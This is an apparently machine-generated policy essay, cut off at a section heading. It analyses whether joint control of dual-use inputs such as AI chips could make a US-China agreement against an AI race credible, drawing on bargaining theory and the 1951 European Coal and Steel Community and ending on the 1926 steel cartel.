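# Joint Control of Dual-Use Inputs as a Commitment Against an AI Arms Race

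## Why states race and how shared control of an input could hold them back

Under joint control of a dual-use input, rival states decide together how much of it to make, who receives it and what recipients may do with it. A dual-use input is something that both civilian industries and armed forces need, such as steel, uranium or artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors built to train and run AI models. Joint control is meant to make a promise of restraint believable, because a state that broke the promise and started to arm would lose its supply. France, West Germany and four neighbours did something like this with coal and steel in 1951. More recent proposals would apply joint control to AI chips and the processing power, or compute, that they provide.

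These proposals respond to the worry that the United States and China will race to build militarily decisive AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why such a race tempts governments. If AI systems help to design their successors, a small lead could grow into a very large one, and some writers think that the first country to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could dominate all the others. A government that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it would prefer a slower pace. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to get to human-level general AI first. Rendall and colleagues object that a state that hurries may lose the race, set off a war, or lose control of the AI. They also think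 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American push to get there first could start the race.

### The commitment problem

If a race is so dangerous for both sides, it is puzzling that they cannot agree to call it off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raised the same puzzle about war. Fighting harms both sides, so before almost any war there should be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon found two good explanations for why rational governments might still fail to reach it.

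One is private information. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

The other is the commitment problem: both parties would gain from a deal, but each expects the other to break it when that becomes advantageous. (Fearon gave disputes over indivisible things as a further, weaker explanation, but Powell (2006) argued that these are really commitment problems too.) Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. The usual remedy for cheating is the threat of later retaliation, but it does not work here because the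 victim would be dead.

Fearon also gives the condition under which peace fails. In peacetime, state A holds a share *x* of the disputed stakes, from 0 to 1. A's chance of winning is *p*<sub>f</sub> if it attacks first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if B does, and war costs the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A leaves B alone only if *x* is at least *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B leaves A alone only if *x* is at most *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. If each side's cost is 0.25, and A wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 30% when it strikes second, any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. If the advantage of striking first grows to 80% against 20%, A demands at least 0.55 while B concedes at most 0.45. No split then holds, although an even one would still leave both far better off than war.

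Fearon doubted that this extreme case, in which one side would want to strike whatever the settlement, occurs often. He did not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they saw a large advantage in attacking first. More commonly, he thought, a first-strike advantage shrinks the set of workable bargains and makes other problems worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem.

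### Two kinds of race

How hard it is to stop a race depends on what a state would do if it were sure its rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race anyway, because racing leaves it better off whatever the rival does. In a trust dilemma, it would hold back too, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The middle column below gives their illustrative payoffs, and the last column gives the same payoffs with one number changed.

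| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

With the payoffs in the middle column, a state needs little trust in the other to hold back. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so it should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification, the ways parties check on each other, could be far from perfect and still work. With the payoffs in the last column, no value of *q* is high enough to make holding back the better choice.

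Much therefore depends on whether racing alone is worth 2 or 12. Katzke and Futerman get their low figure by accepting the premise of the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then rivals have every reason to attack the project before it finishes, a loss of control would be catastrophic, and whoever ran the system at home would hold more power than a democracy can check. This argument is reasonable, but it works only if governments accept all of it. A government that is confident it can control its AI and welcomes a permanent lead will put the value closer to 12. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe how a frightened government could race as well. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance that its own project escapes control, and a 20% chance that China will otherwise build superintelligence, which it regards as equally bad. If it cares above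 all about its own survival, it will go ahead.

Fearon was dismissive of trust dilemmas as a cause of war because he thought communication would easily resolve them, at least between two states. If he is right and the AI race is a trust dilemma, then talks and some modest checking should be enough, and joint control is more than states need. Joint control becomes worth considering when at least one side may be in the last column, since the threat of a cut-off (withdrawing the shared input from a party that has broken the agreement) is meant to lower that payoff of 12 to below 10. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this can work, because they think no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs once survival is at stake.

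### Hostages

People have long made promises believable by putting something valuable at risk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) recommended studying how people without trust or courts have kept agreements. Ancient enemies, for example, exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass to rule out poison. Schelling regarded nuclear deterrence as a hostage exchange on a vast scale, in which whole populations are hostages while staying at home. He also mentions partners who tear a treasure map in half, or who let one carry the gun and the other the ammunition. Splitting the gun from the ammunition is the closest example in the book to joint control of an input. It punishes betrayal without anyone having to be hurt, because a partner who leaves alone cannot fire the gun.

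Schelling wrote that enforcement requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. States have no such authority above them. The only penalty they can rely on is one the injured party can impose by itself as it denounces the agreement. Cutting off a jointly controlled input can be such a penalty.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, brought hostages into economics. He observed that credible commitments and credible threats both tend to involve irreversible, specialized investments, but that commitments are made reciprocally to protect a relationship, while threats are one-sided. A factory that runs only on a partner's deliveries would be such an investment. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, sets out when a hostage is enough to secure trust. One person decides whether to trust another, who gets *R* for honouring the trust and a larger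 amount, *T*, for abusing it. The first person foresees the abuse and refuses, so both lose. Suppose the second person first posts a hostage that he forfeits if he cheats. Trust becomes safe if the hostage's value to him, *K*, is greater than *T* − *R*, even if the hostage is worth nothing to the person holding it. With a *T* of 12 and an *R* of 10, as in the table, a hostage worth 3 is enough.

A hostage must be valuable to the person who gives it, and outsiders may find that value hard to judge. Schelling noted that a king who sends his daughter to the enemy's court may be unable to prove that he does not secretly dislike her. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of William Marshal, whose father handed him to King Stephen of England as a boy, then broke the agreement anyway, remarking that he had the means to make better sons. Stephen could not bring himself to hang the child.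 The arrangement failed because the father thought he could replace his son and because Stephen would not carry out the threat. Cutting off an input can fail for the same reasons. The state that loses the input may soon make its own, and the supplier may decide not to act because it would lose a customer.

A supplier that is reluctant to cut off an input can threaten small reductions instead, as Schelling suggested in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A government receiving foreign aid may not believe a threat to end all aid over one misuse of funds, because that would hurt both governments so much. A threat to reduce aid slightly for each small misuse is easy to believe, and it becomes persuasive once the recipient has seen it carried out a few times. A penalty that grows over time has the same advantage. Schelling remarked that landlords get tenants out more easily by shutting off the utilities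 than by threatening eviction. Deliveries of an industrial input come in monthly amounts, so a supplier can reduce them a little at a time.

### Four ways to share or withhold an input

Rivals can stand in several relations over a dual-use input, and people often run them together.

| Arrangement | How the rival gets the input | The rival's say over it | Effect of starting to race |
|---|---|---|---|
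| Ordinary trade | Buys it, usually from one of several sellers | None | None, unless a seller objects |
| Mutual dependence | Buys it from a state that needs something in return | None, apart from its own power to retaliate | Whatever the other side chooses |
| Joint control | Receives it under common rules | A share in the decisions | A cut-off on agreed grounds |
| Denial | Does not get it, or gets a weaker version | None | Little left to lose |

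Denial may slow a rival down, but a state that already goes without the input loses nothing by racing and has a strong reason to develop a substitute. Mutual dependence gives each side something to lose, but the risk isn't tied to arms. Either government can use its leverage in a tariff dispute, much as the United States and China have used export controls on chips and rare earths since 2022. Joint control is the only one of the four arrangements that requires the rival's consent to the whole arrangement and gives it a say in running it. This makes it the hardest to set up, because each government has to accept a foreign voice in decisions that its own military cares about.

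### When racing pays

Raub's condition turns into a rough test for a state that is thinking about breakout, which means leaving or breaking the agreement in order to race. Let *G* be what the state gains each month from its lead and *t* the number of months from the breach until the cut-off bites. Let *C* be what it loses each month under shortage and *h* the number of months that the shortage lasts. Racing pays when

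*G* × *t* > *C* × *h*.

The left side is the temptation, or what the state gains by racing, and the right side is the hostage, or what it loses when the input is cut off. Suppose, in invented units, that *G* is 4 per month, *C* is 3 per month, and the state needs 24 months after the cut-off to make or buy a substitute. If the partners take 6 months to detect the breach and decide what to do, and the state has no stockpile, it gains 24 and loses 72, so racing leaves it worse off. With a 12-month stockpile, the shortage doesn't start until month 18 and lasts only 12 months. The state then gains 72 and loses 36, so it is better off racing.

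| Case | *t* | *h* | Gain | Loss | Does racing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stockpile | 6 | 24 | 24 | 72 | No |
| 12-month stockpile | 18 | 12 | 72 | 36 | Yes |
| No stockpile, 20 months to detect and decide | 20 | 24 | 80 | 72 | Yes |
| No stockpile, replacement in 6 months | 6 | 6 | 24 | 18 | Yes |

A stockpile is especially harmful because each month of it both lengthens the gain and shortens the loss. With these numbers, a reserve of about seven months is enough for the gain to outweigh the loss. If the state had no reserve, the partners could delay their response for almost 18 months before that happened.

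The test assumes that the monthly amounts are constant, that a loss in two years matters as much as a gain today, and that the partners will notice the breach and actually cut off supply. It also assumes that the state starts work on a substitute only at the cut-off, though a state planning to cheat would surely start earlier. The test fits AI chips even less well, because chips already in a data center keep computing after deliveries stop, so every installed chip is a sort of stockpile.

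The test's most important assumption is that the gain ends when the cut-off takes effect. If the lead is instead permanent and keeps yielding 4 a month, the total gain passes the loss of 72 after a year and a half and keeps growing, so no finite shortage can match it. If the racing state can disarm its rival within the first 6 months, the partners may never get to impose the shortage. This is the gunslingers' situation again, and Katzke and Futerman's doubt about commitments is most convincing here. They add that AI gives a decisive advantage only if its military value arrives in a sudden leap, because rivals can match or disrupt a gradual improvement. Joint control of an input therefore looks most useful against a race for advantages that build up slowly, but the fears that drive the AI race are mainly about sudden advantages.

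### Why inspection is so hard to agree on

Six months to detect a breach may be optimistic, because a state has to let inspectors in before they can find anything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the main obstacle to arms control in general is that inspections thorough enough to show a state is keeping its word may also reveal where its forces are weak or how best to attack them.

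The model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The more open the first state is, the more likely the second is to catch it arming, and cheating is worth the risk if openness falls below some minimum. But openness may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement if openness exceeds some maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. The minimum rises when the forbidden weapon is quick to build, makes a great difference, or resembles something civilian, as dual-use technologies normally do.

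Coe and Vaynman also reach a more hopeful result, which they call counterintuitive. If inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The watching state would learn of a breach at once and could respond as well as it could have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing. On this account, even the prospect of a permanent lead, which defeats the racing test, can rule out a deal only if inspection also reveals other secrets.

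The theory draws support from cases that together cover almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The outside world was never reassured, and the 2003 invasion followed. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count well enough from outside. Schelling had seen the same problem for the United States. Hurricane winds once disabled a very large part of the B-36 bomber force, then the main American means of nuclear retaliation, and he thought it much better for an enemy to know only in a general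 way that such things can happen.

Whether arms control could work for AI depends on what inspectors have to look at. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control over AI in general to fail, because civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and AI will spread through both. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, which under present methods need the largest data centers, and they suggest keeping military computing out of those buildings so that inspectors see less of it. They concede that inspection gets harder if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Coe and Vaynman's comparison supports controlling an earlier stage of production. Fissile material is made slowly in a few large plants, while turning it into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases. A ban on producing the material therefore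 needs much less intrusive inspection than a ban on building bombs.

### Who makes AI chips

AI chips also come from a few very large plants. A firm such as Nvidia designs the circuits and usually leaves manufacturing to others. A foundry builds the circuits in layers on silicon wafers. For the finest layers, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns with very short-wavelength light. Separate factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it from idling. Advanced packaging then mounts the processor and memory side by side in one unit.

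Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, list the few firms on which this process depends:

| Step | Leading firms in 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), almost all of them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States), the only three makers |
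| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no alternative of comparable scale or yield |

Design is less of a bottleneck, since large technology companies such as Google also design their own AI chips. This narrow supply chain has produced the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that now exist, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

This concentration should make the replacement time in the racing test long. A state that lost access to the whole chain would have to reproduce several technologies that only one to three firms in the world have mastered. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, or probably in the next few years. They also judge that a halt to all production is feasible because so few plants exist. They expect this to weaken as developers get dangerous capabilities from less compute,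 because simpler chips from smaller factories would then be enough. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that governments would certainly raise.

None of the firms in the table is Chinese. The United States also relies on foreign plants, but these are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments are its allies or partners. The current supply chain is therefore well suited to denying chips to China, which has no say in it. In Schelling's terms, only one side holds a hostage. A cut-off would constrain the United States too only if those governments were willing to withhold chips from an American project, or if China withheld something that American industry cannot quickly replace, such as rare earths.

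## Pooling coal and steel: France, Germany and the treaty of 1951

Control of German coal and steel after the Second World War was also one-sided, although here the weaker side owned the mines. The Ruhr, in western Germany, was the most industrialised region in Europe and had supplied the German war effort under Hitler. France wanted to prevent this from happening again, but its steelmakers also needed German coke, a fuel made by baking coal and burned in blast furnaces, to rebuild their industry.

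### The Ruhr under foreign control

According to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, a short history from an online archive on European integration, France asked its allies in February 1947 to put the Ruhr's industries under an international organisation that would also distribute their output. Britain and the United States were more interested in reviving German industry, because the rest of Western Europe needed its products. They handed management of the mines to a German agency that November. A year later they left it to a future German government to decide who should own the mines and steelworks.

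In April 1949, France got an International Authority for the Ruhr. Under its founding text, CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), the Authority divided the region's coal, coke and steel between German users and export. France, Britain, the United States and Germany had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions needed eight of the fifteen votes. The occupying powers cast Germany's votes until they judged a German government ready to do so. The Authority's investigators could question witnesses and examine records and plants. If Germany defaulted, the other six governments would decide what measures to recommend.

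The agreement also provided a way to cut off materials for weapons. The occupation authorities kept the power to control deliveries of Ruhr coal, coke and steel to any industry that the Allies had banned or limited for security reasons. After the occupation, this power was to pass to an international body or, failing that, to the Ruhr Authority, where only the foreign governments could use it.

On paper this was stronger than anything in the treaty that replaced it. But Germany had not helped design it, and French mines and steelworks were exempt. Most Germans resented the Authority as an arm of the occupation. Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first Chancellor in 1949, wanted it extended to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg coalfields and steel districts, and made this a condition for recognising it.

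The other Allied controls were weakening as well. An Allied agreement limited German crude steel production to 11.1 million tons a year but allowed more where it would help Western defence (FCDO, 1951). German steelworks were already producing at annual rates of 12 to 13.3 million tons, and British officials considered the limit largely unworkable. In a secret Cabinet paper, *Schuman Treaty* (Foreign Office, 1951), the British foreign secretary told his colleagues that the controls were getting harder to enforce and that Britain had kept at least one of them solely to please the French.

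*The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) points out that by 1949 the United States clearly planned to create a sovereign Germany largely free of foreign oversight. France could see this coming, and it faced a commitment problem. Germany could promise to share its coal and stay peaceful, but within a few years nobody would be able to hold it to that promise.

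### What Schuman proposed

Jean Monnet, who ran France's postwar modernization plan, thought that trying to hold German industry down would fail. He gave French ministers his reasons in a memorandum of 3 May 1950, which Acheson (1950) summarized for Washington in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*. Monnet argued that French steel could not compete with German steel, partly because of the price of coal. He expected Germany to ask to raise its steel capacity to 14 million tons, and France to resist but give way when the Americans insisted. German dumping would follow, then French protection, then a return of the prewar cartels in which steelmakers had divided up markets. Germany would turn to the east for trade and end up with political commitments there. He proposed instead to give French and German industry the same starting point under a new international authority.

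Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan on 9 May 1950. A High Authority of independent members would make decisions binding on both countries and supply them with coal and steel on identical terms. Other European countries could join. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* gives the full text, including the promise that the resulting solidarity in production would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

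Schuman did not explain how this would work, but it might have worked in two different ways. If the High Authority decided what each steelworks made, neither government could switch its mills to arms without the other finding out and having a chance to object. Alternatively, free trade might lead the two industries to specialise until neither country could make all the steel it needed for a war on its own. The first mechanism depends on the High Authority's powers, and the second on how far the industries merged. Neither involves a rule against weapons, and the declaration doesn't propose one. Schuman made a more modest claim in a private letter two days earlier, *Letter from Robert Schuman to Konrad Adenauer* (1950), where he wrote that the plan would permanently steer economic relations between the two countries towards peaceful cooperation.

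Some of the people behind the plan did not expect it to keep Germany disarmed. A senior member of Monnet's group told American diplomats that, in his personal view, the plan's aim was to end French fear of German aggression. Acheson reported him as saying that once that fear had gone, France would have no basis for opposing German rearmament. The question became urgent after the Korean War broke out that June and the United States pressed for German troops. By October Monnet was writing to Schuman about how this was affecting the negotiations.

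Germany wanted equality in return. According to the Foreign Office paper, the French government had to tell Bonn that it would press to abolish Allied controls over German heavy industry in order to secure Germany's signature. The treaty was therefore an exchange in which Germany gave up sole control of its coal and steel, while France gave up controls that it was probably going to lose anyway and put its own industry under the same rules.

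### What the High Authority could do

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951. The treaty (in English in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, 1951) gave the High Authority nine members, with no more than two from any country. They decided by majority vote and could not take instructions from governments. A Council of national ministers had to approve some of the strongest measures, and a Court heard appeals. The Dutch had insisted on the Council to limit the independence of Monnet's planners. The mines and steelworks stayed with their existing owners.

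The High Authority could demand any information it needed for its work from coal and steel firms, and it could have the answers checked. Its inspectors had the same powers on a member's territory as that state's own tax officials, although it had to notify the state of their mission. A firm that evaded its questions or knowingly gave false answers faced a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the violation lasted. The High Authority had to protect trade secrets, and a firm could sue for damages if it did not. This is close to the kind of inspection that Coe and Vaynman think makes agreements possible, since it could reveal a breach without exposing much else. Under the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, the High Authority could use these powers as soon as it took office, before the common market opened.

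The High Authority also charged firms a levy on the coal and steel they produced, which could not exceed 1% of average value unless two thirds of the Council agreed. The levy gave the Authority its own income and a reason to track output.

The High Authority's control over investment was weaker. It could make firms submit their plans in advance and could publish an opinion on each. An unfavourable opinion was binding only if the project needed subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty prohibited, and even then the firm could go ahead with its own money. A firm that used other funds despite such an opinion could be fined up to the amount it had wrongly spent. The Foreign Office nonetheless thought this article of the treaty would be Britain's best long-term safeguard against an excessive increase in German steel capacity. French officials would not say they meant to use it this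 way.

In a slump, the High Authority could declare a "manifest crisis" and set production quotas if the Council agreed. In a serious shortage, the Council was to decide by unanimous vote how to share out coal and steel. If the ministers could not agree, the High Authority would divide the supply among the member states according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal or steel came from. This meant no single government could block rationing by refusing to vote for it. Firms that failed to make the required deliveries, or diverted them from their proper use, faced fines of up to twice the value of those deliveries.

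The drafters also meant this procedure to keep steel available for weapons, though it looks ideal for keeping steel away from a secret arms program. In talks with British and American officials in May 1951, the French negotiator Étienne Hirsch explained why the decision passed to the High Authority when the Council was deadlocked. West Germany was not yet in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), and he worried that it would disregard the needs of Western defence and use its vote to keep steel from other countries' weapons.

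The treaty also banned agreements to fix prices or share markets, and required approval for mergers. If firms merged illegally, the High Authority could order them to separate and could force a sale. These rules mattered in the Ruhr, where steel companies had owned coal mines. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner in Germany, warned Adenauer in February 1951 that such companies might again be able to expand while a coal shortage held back steelmakers elsewhere in Europe. The Foreign Office's *Organisation of the German Coal, Iron and Steel Industries* (1951) shows that how much coal German steel firms could own was still unsettled that March.

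Action against a member state was slow. The High Authority had to hear the government, issue a reasoned decision and set a deadline, and the government then had two months to appeal. If the government lost and still did not comply, the High Authority needed a two-thirds majority in the Council to act. It could then withhold money it owed the state, or let the other members depart from free-trade rules to correct the effects of the breach. Those rules banned restrictions on the movement of coal and steel, so an exception could have been an embargo. The state could also appeal against these measures.

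### If Germany had rearmed in secret

The table lists each power and the easiest way around it in the case that France feared most.

| Power | What it might have revealed or stopped | How Germany could have got around it |
|---|---|---|
| Information and inspection | Unreported output, or odd deliveries from a steelworks | Sell the steel openly to a civilian firm that makes weapons |
| Levy on output | Tonnage that did not match the tax paid | Pay the tax |
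| Advance notice of investment | New furnaces and rolling mills | Use existing mills, or finance new ones from profits |
| Rationing in a shortage | A share of steel larger than its partners would accept | Divert part of the national share, which the government distributed |
| Cartel and merger rules | A new Ruhr trust | Place orders with separate firms |
| Action against a state | A broken treaty obligation, after months of procedure | Rearm without breaking a rule on coal or steel |

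The High Authority could learn from a steelworks' books who had bought its steel, but it had no general right to inspect the buyer's factory. Total output figures would have been of little use for detecting a secret arms program. Suppose Germany had diverted 2% of an annual output of 12 million tons to such a program. At 40 tons of steel per tank, those 240,000 tons would have been enough for 6,000 tanks a year, but a 2% difference is easily hidden by normal fluctuations in the steel trade. Inspectors would have needed more specific evidence, such as a maker of farm machinery buying armour plate.

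When the treaty was signed, the Allies relied on the Military Security Board, not the pool, to check whether Germany was making weapons. The United States, Britain and France had set up the Board in 1949 to oversee German disarmament, and Germany had no say in it. In the May 1951 talks, French officials said that all limits on German steel capacity should disappear once the treaty was ratified (Foreign Office 1951). The Board's controls over the end uses of finished steel would remain, however.

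If the other members had caught Germany cheating, they would also have had little to withhold. Germany had the coal and could import iron ore from Sweden as well as from France, so a German coal embargo would have hurt French steelmakers much more than a French ore embargo would have hurt German ones. In Schelling's terms, France had put up the more valuable hostage. The treaty made export restrictions and discrimination between buyers illegal and entitled France to a share of the coal in a shortage, so it protected France against a cut-off much better than it enabled France to threaten one.

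The treaty did let the High Authority temporarily bar the Community's firms from selling to a buyer that repeatedly broke the rules on fair dealing. Governments were evidently willing to let an international body stop deliveries to a company over its purchasing practices, but they provided no similar measure against a state that was building an army.

### The Community in practice

Alter and Steinberg studied the Community's fifty years and concluded that it mainly lacked the power it appeared to have. When the common market in coal and iron ore opened in February 1953, the tariffs and quotas that members had agreed to abolish did not exist. Governments kept the real barriers, which were cheap loans, tax breaks and price controls. France violated the treaty by continuing to control domestic steel prices, and it encouraged mergers that arguably broke the treaty's competition rules. The Allies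 and the German government relaxed the break-up of the Ruhr companies by 1952 and abandoned it by 1958, so the trusts that had worried France in 1947 could re-form.

Even price lists were hard to enforce. Firms were supposed to publish their prices and keep to them, but the High Authority admitted in 1954 that most did not. It responded by allowing them to deviate by up to 2.5%. French and Italian steelmakers challenged this tolerance, and the Court struck it down. Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority was the only body really being held to the rules. Secret rearmament is a much more serious matter than price cheating, and inspectors would no doubt have worked harder to detect it. Still, the High Authority could not stop firms from openly breaking a rule, even though it had the power to inspect their books.

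The Court was slow too. In 1956 the Dutch Coal Association challenged a German miners' bonus that gave German coal an advantage. The Court ruled against the bonus in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964. Eight years from complaint to compliance may be tolerable in a dispute over subsidies, but with the invented numbers used to illustrate the racing test, a delay of about 18 months was enough to make cheating worthwhile.

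Meanwhile the shared input became easier to replace. France's main economic reason for proposing the pool had been to secure coking coal, but shipping costs fell and American coking coal became plentiful and cheap, so France soon had another source. Steel sold well in the 1950s, but the critical shortage that Monnet had designed the treaty for did not occur.

The Community's first big test came in 1958 and 1959, when European mines were producing more coal than they could sell and world prices were falling. The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, which would have let it set quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted the High Authority's help. Germany, France and Italy refused in May 1959, agreeing only to some aid for Belgium and insisting that national governments should deal with the rest. Alter and Steinberg call this veto "in some ways" the Community's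 death knell.

The vote suggests that a power requiring governments' consent is limited by their willingness to use it. France and Germany, the two countries the plan was meant to bind, sided together to keep the High Authority out of their coal industries. The vote is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a military threat, however. Quotas would have put miners out of work, and ministers who objected to that might have acted quite differently on evidence of secret arms.

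Governments finally declared a manifest crisis in 1981, this time in steel. Compulsory quotas covered about 80% of steel products, but governments still rescued their own firms, many of which broke the rules. One of Alter and Steinberg's explanations for the change is that the treaty was due to expire in 2002, so governments could grant extraordinary powers without fearing that they would become permanent. The expiry date may have made ministers more willing to let the common institutions act, even though it looks like a weakness in the treaty.

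### Why the peace held

France and Germany have not fought since 1945, and supporters of the Community give it part of the credit. The European Union, which grew out of the Community, maintains that its founders were right to see merging economic interests as a first step towards a more united Europe. Historians who have studied the Community's record have been more sceptical.

The economic historian Alan Milward stressed national economic interest, arguing that governments pooled coal and steel because it suited their plans for reconstruction, and that French plans needed German coal. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) similarly describes the Community as the result of ordinary political bargaining, with France determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry. John Gillingham found that older industrial arrangements largely survived. In a passage that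 Alter and Steinberg quote, he judged that the Community had not reformed business practices or shifted economic policy away from national governments. But he also credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for dominance in heavy industry that had wrecked every large-scale attempt to reorganise the continent since 1918. In a later chapter, *The European Coal and Steel Community* (1995), he called the Community's creation a watershed in twentieth-century history, the start of a process that was turning formerly warring states into a political and economic federation. Alter and Steinberg reach a similar position, that the rules mostly failed but still mattered politically because of the assurance they gave about Germany.

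The Community may have helped to keep the peace even if all the criticism of its economic record is right. If France and Germany were in a trust dilemma, each willing to hold back if the other did, a weak institution may have been enough. Joining meant opening a country's steelworks' books to foreigners, which a government with aggressive plans would have had reason to avoid. In that case, the pool worked by reassurance, and Schuman was wrong to claim that war would be "materially impossible". The High Authority did not run the mills and the two national industries never really merged, so neither of the mechanisms that could have made his claim true was working well.

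There were also other reasons for peace. NATO was founded in 1949, a year before Schuman's announcement, and it gave France an American guarantee against any attacker. American, British and French troops stayed in West Germany, and it is hard to see how a German government could have attacked France while they were there. Both countries also feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and then rearmed openly, with the consent of its allies, so the secret rearmament that the pool might have helped to detect never happened.

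Comparisons with other countries can help separate these causes. Britain, Norway and Denmark had all fought Germany. They joined NATO but stayed out of the coal and steel pool in the 1950s. None of them fought Germany again, so the pool was probably not necessary for peace among members of the alliance. The alliance was not always sufficient either, since Greece and Turkey were both members when they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. The comparison is imperfect because none of the three northern countries had France's history of repeated invasion across a land border with Germany.

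The timing of French decisions also suggests that Britain's promise of troops did more than the pool to calm French fears. If the pool had calmed them much, France should have become readier to accept German soldiers once it was running. But in August 1954, eighteen months after the common market opened, the French parliament rejected a European army that would have included them. It accepted German membership of NATO a few months later, after Britain had promised to keep troops on the continent. The rejection also had other causes, however, including French reluctance to give up control of France's own army.

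The most useful evidence would come from military and cabinet archives of the 1950s. If French estimates of German strength relied on the High Authority's figures, or if German ministers dropped a military order because the Authority's inspectors would have seen it, the pool provided real verification. If French planners counted the Allied divisions in Germany and ignored the steel statistics, the troops deserve most of the credit.

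## Dependence without joint control: the steel cartel of 1926 and the oil embargo of 1941

French and German steelmakers had already tried working together before 1951, agreeing in 1926 to limit their output, but Germany rearmed anyway. Japan depended even more heavily on a rival. It got most of its oil from the United States, and when the Americans cut off the supply in 1941, Japan attacked them. Neither case involved joint control. The steel firms divided up markets but had no say over armaments, and Japan had no say in whether the oil would keep coming.

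### A pact among steelmakers

On 30 September 1926, steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg founded the International Steel Agreement, a cartel that limited production to raise prices. Steelmakers from Austria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia joined early the next year. Every quarter a committee set the total output, and each country could make a fixed share of it. Barbezat (1989), in *Cooperation and Rivalry in the International Steel Cartel, 1926–1933*, gives the opening shares of a yearly total of 25,278,000 tons. Germany had 40.45%, France 31.89%, Belgium 12.57%, Luxembourg 8.55%, and the Saar, a German territory then under the League of Nations, 6.54%. If the total grew by four million tons, Germany's share would rise to 43.18% and the others would shrink.

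The members enforced the quotas with payments. According to *Les effets de la grande crise sur les relations franco-allemandes* (Berger, 1995), each country paid $1 into a common fund for every ton it made and $4 for every ton above its quota. A country that stayed below its quota got $2 for each missing ton, up to a tenth of the quota. A Swiss trust company monitored the output figures.

German mills soon exceeded their quota. A French newspaper reported in January 1927 that Germany had paid $2.69 million in penalties in four months. The German producers demanded a larger share and threatened to leave the cartel unless France and Germany concluded a long-term trade treaty. In *International Cooperation and Domestic Cartel Control*, a summary of his dissertation, Barbezat confirms that Germany paid the most in penalties, though less than the press reported. The members later reduced the penalty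 to $1 a ton for the first 7.5% above quota and $2 from there up to 10%, but kept the $4 rate beyond that. Barbezat concluded that the cartel could not fix its members' shares of production but did limit trade between them.

Even the full penalty of $4 a ton would have meant little to a government buying weapons. For a tank that takes 40 tons of steel, it comes to $160.

### Why the cartel did not restrain Germany

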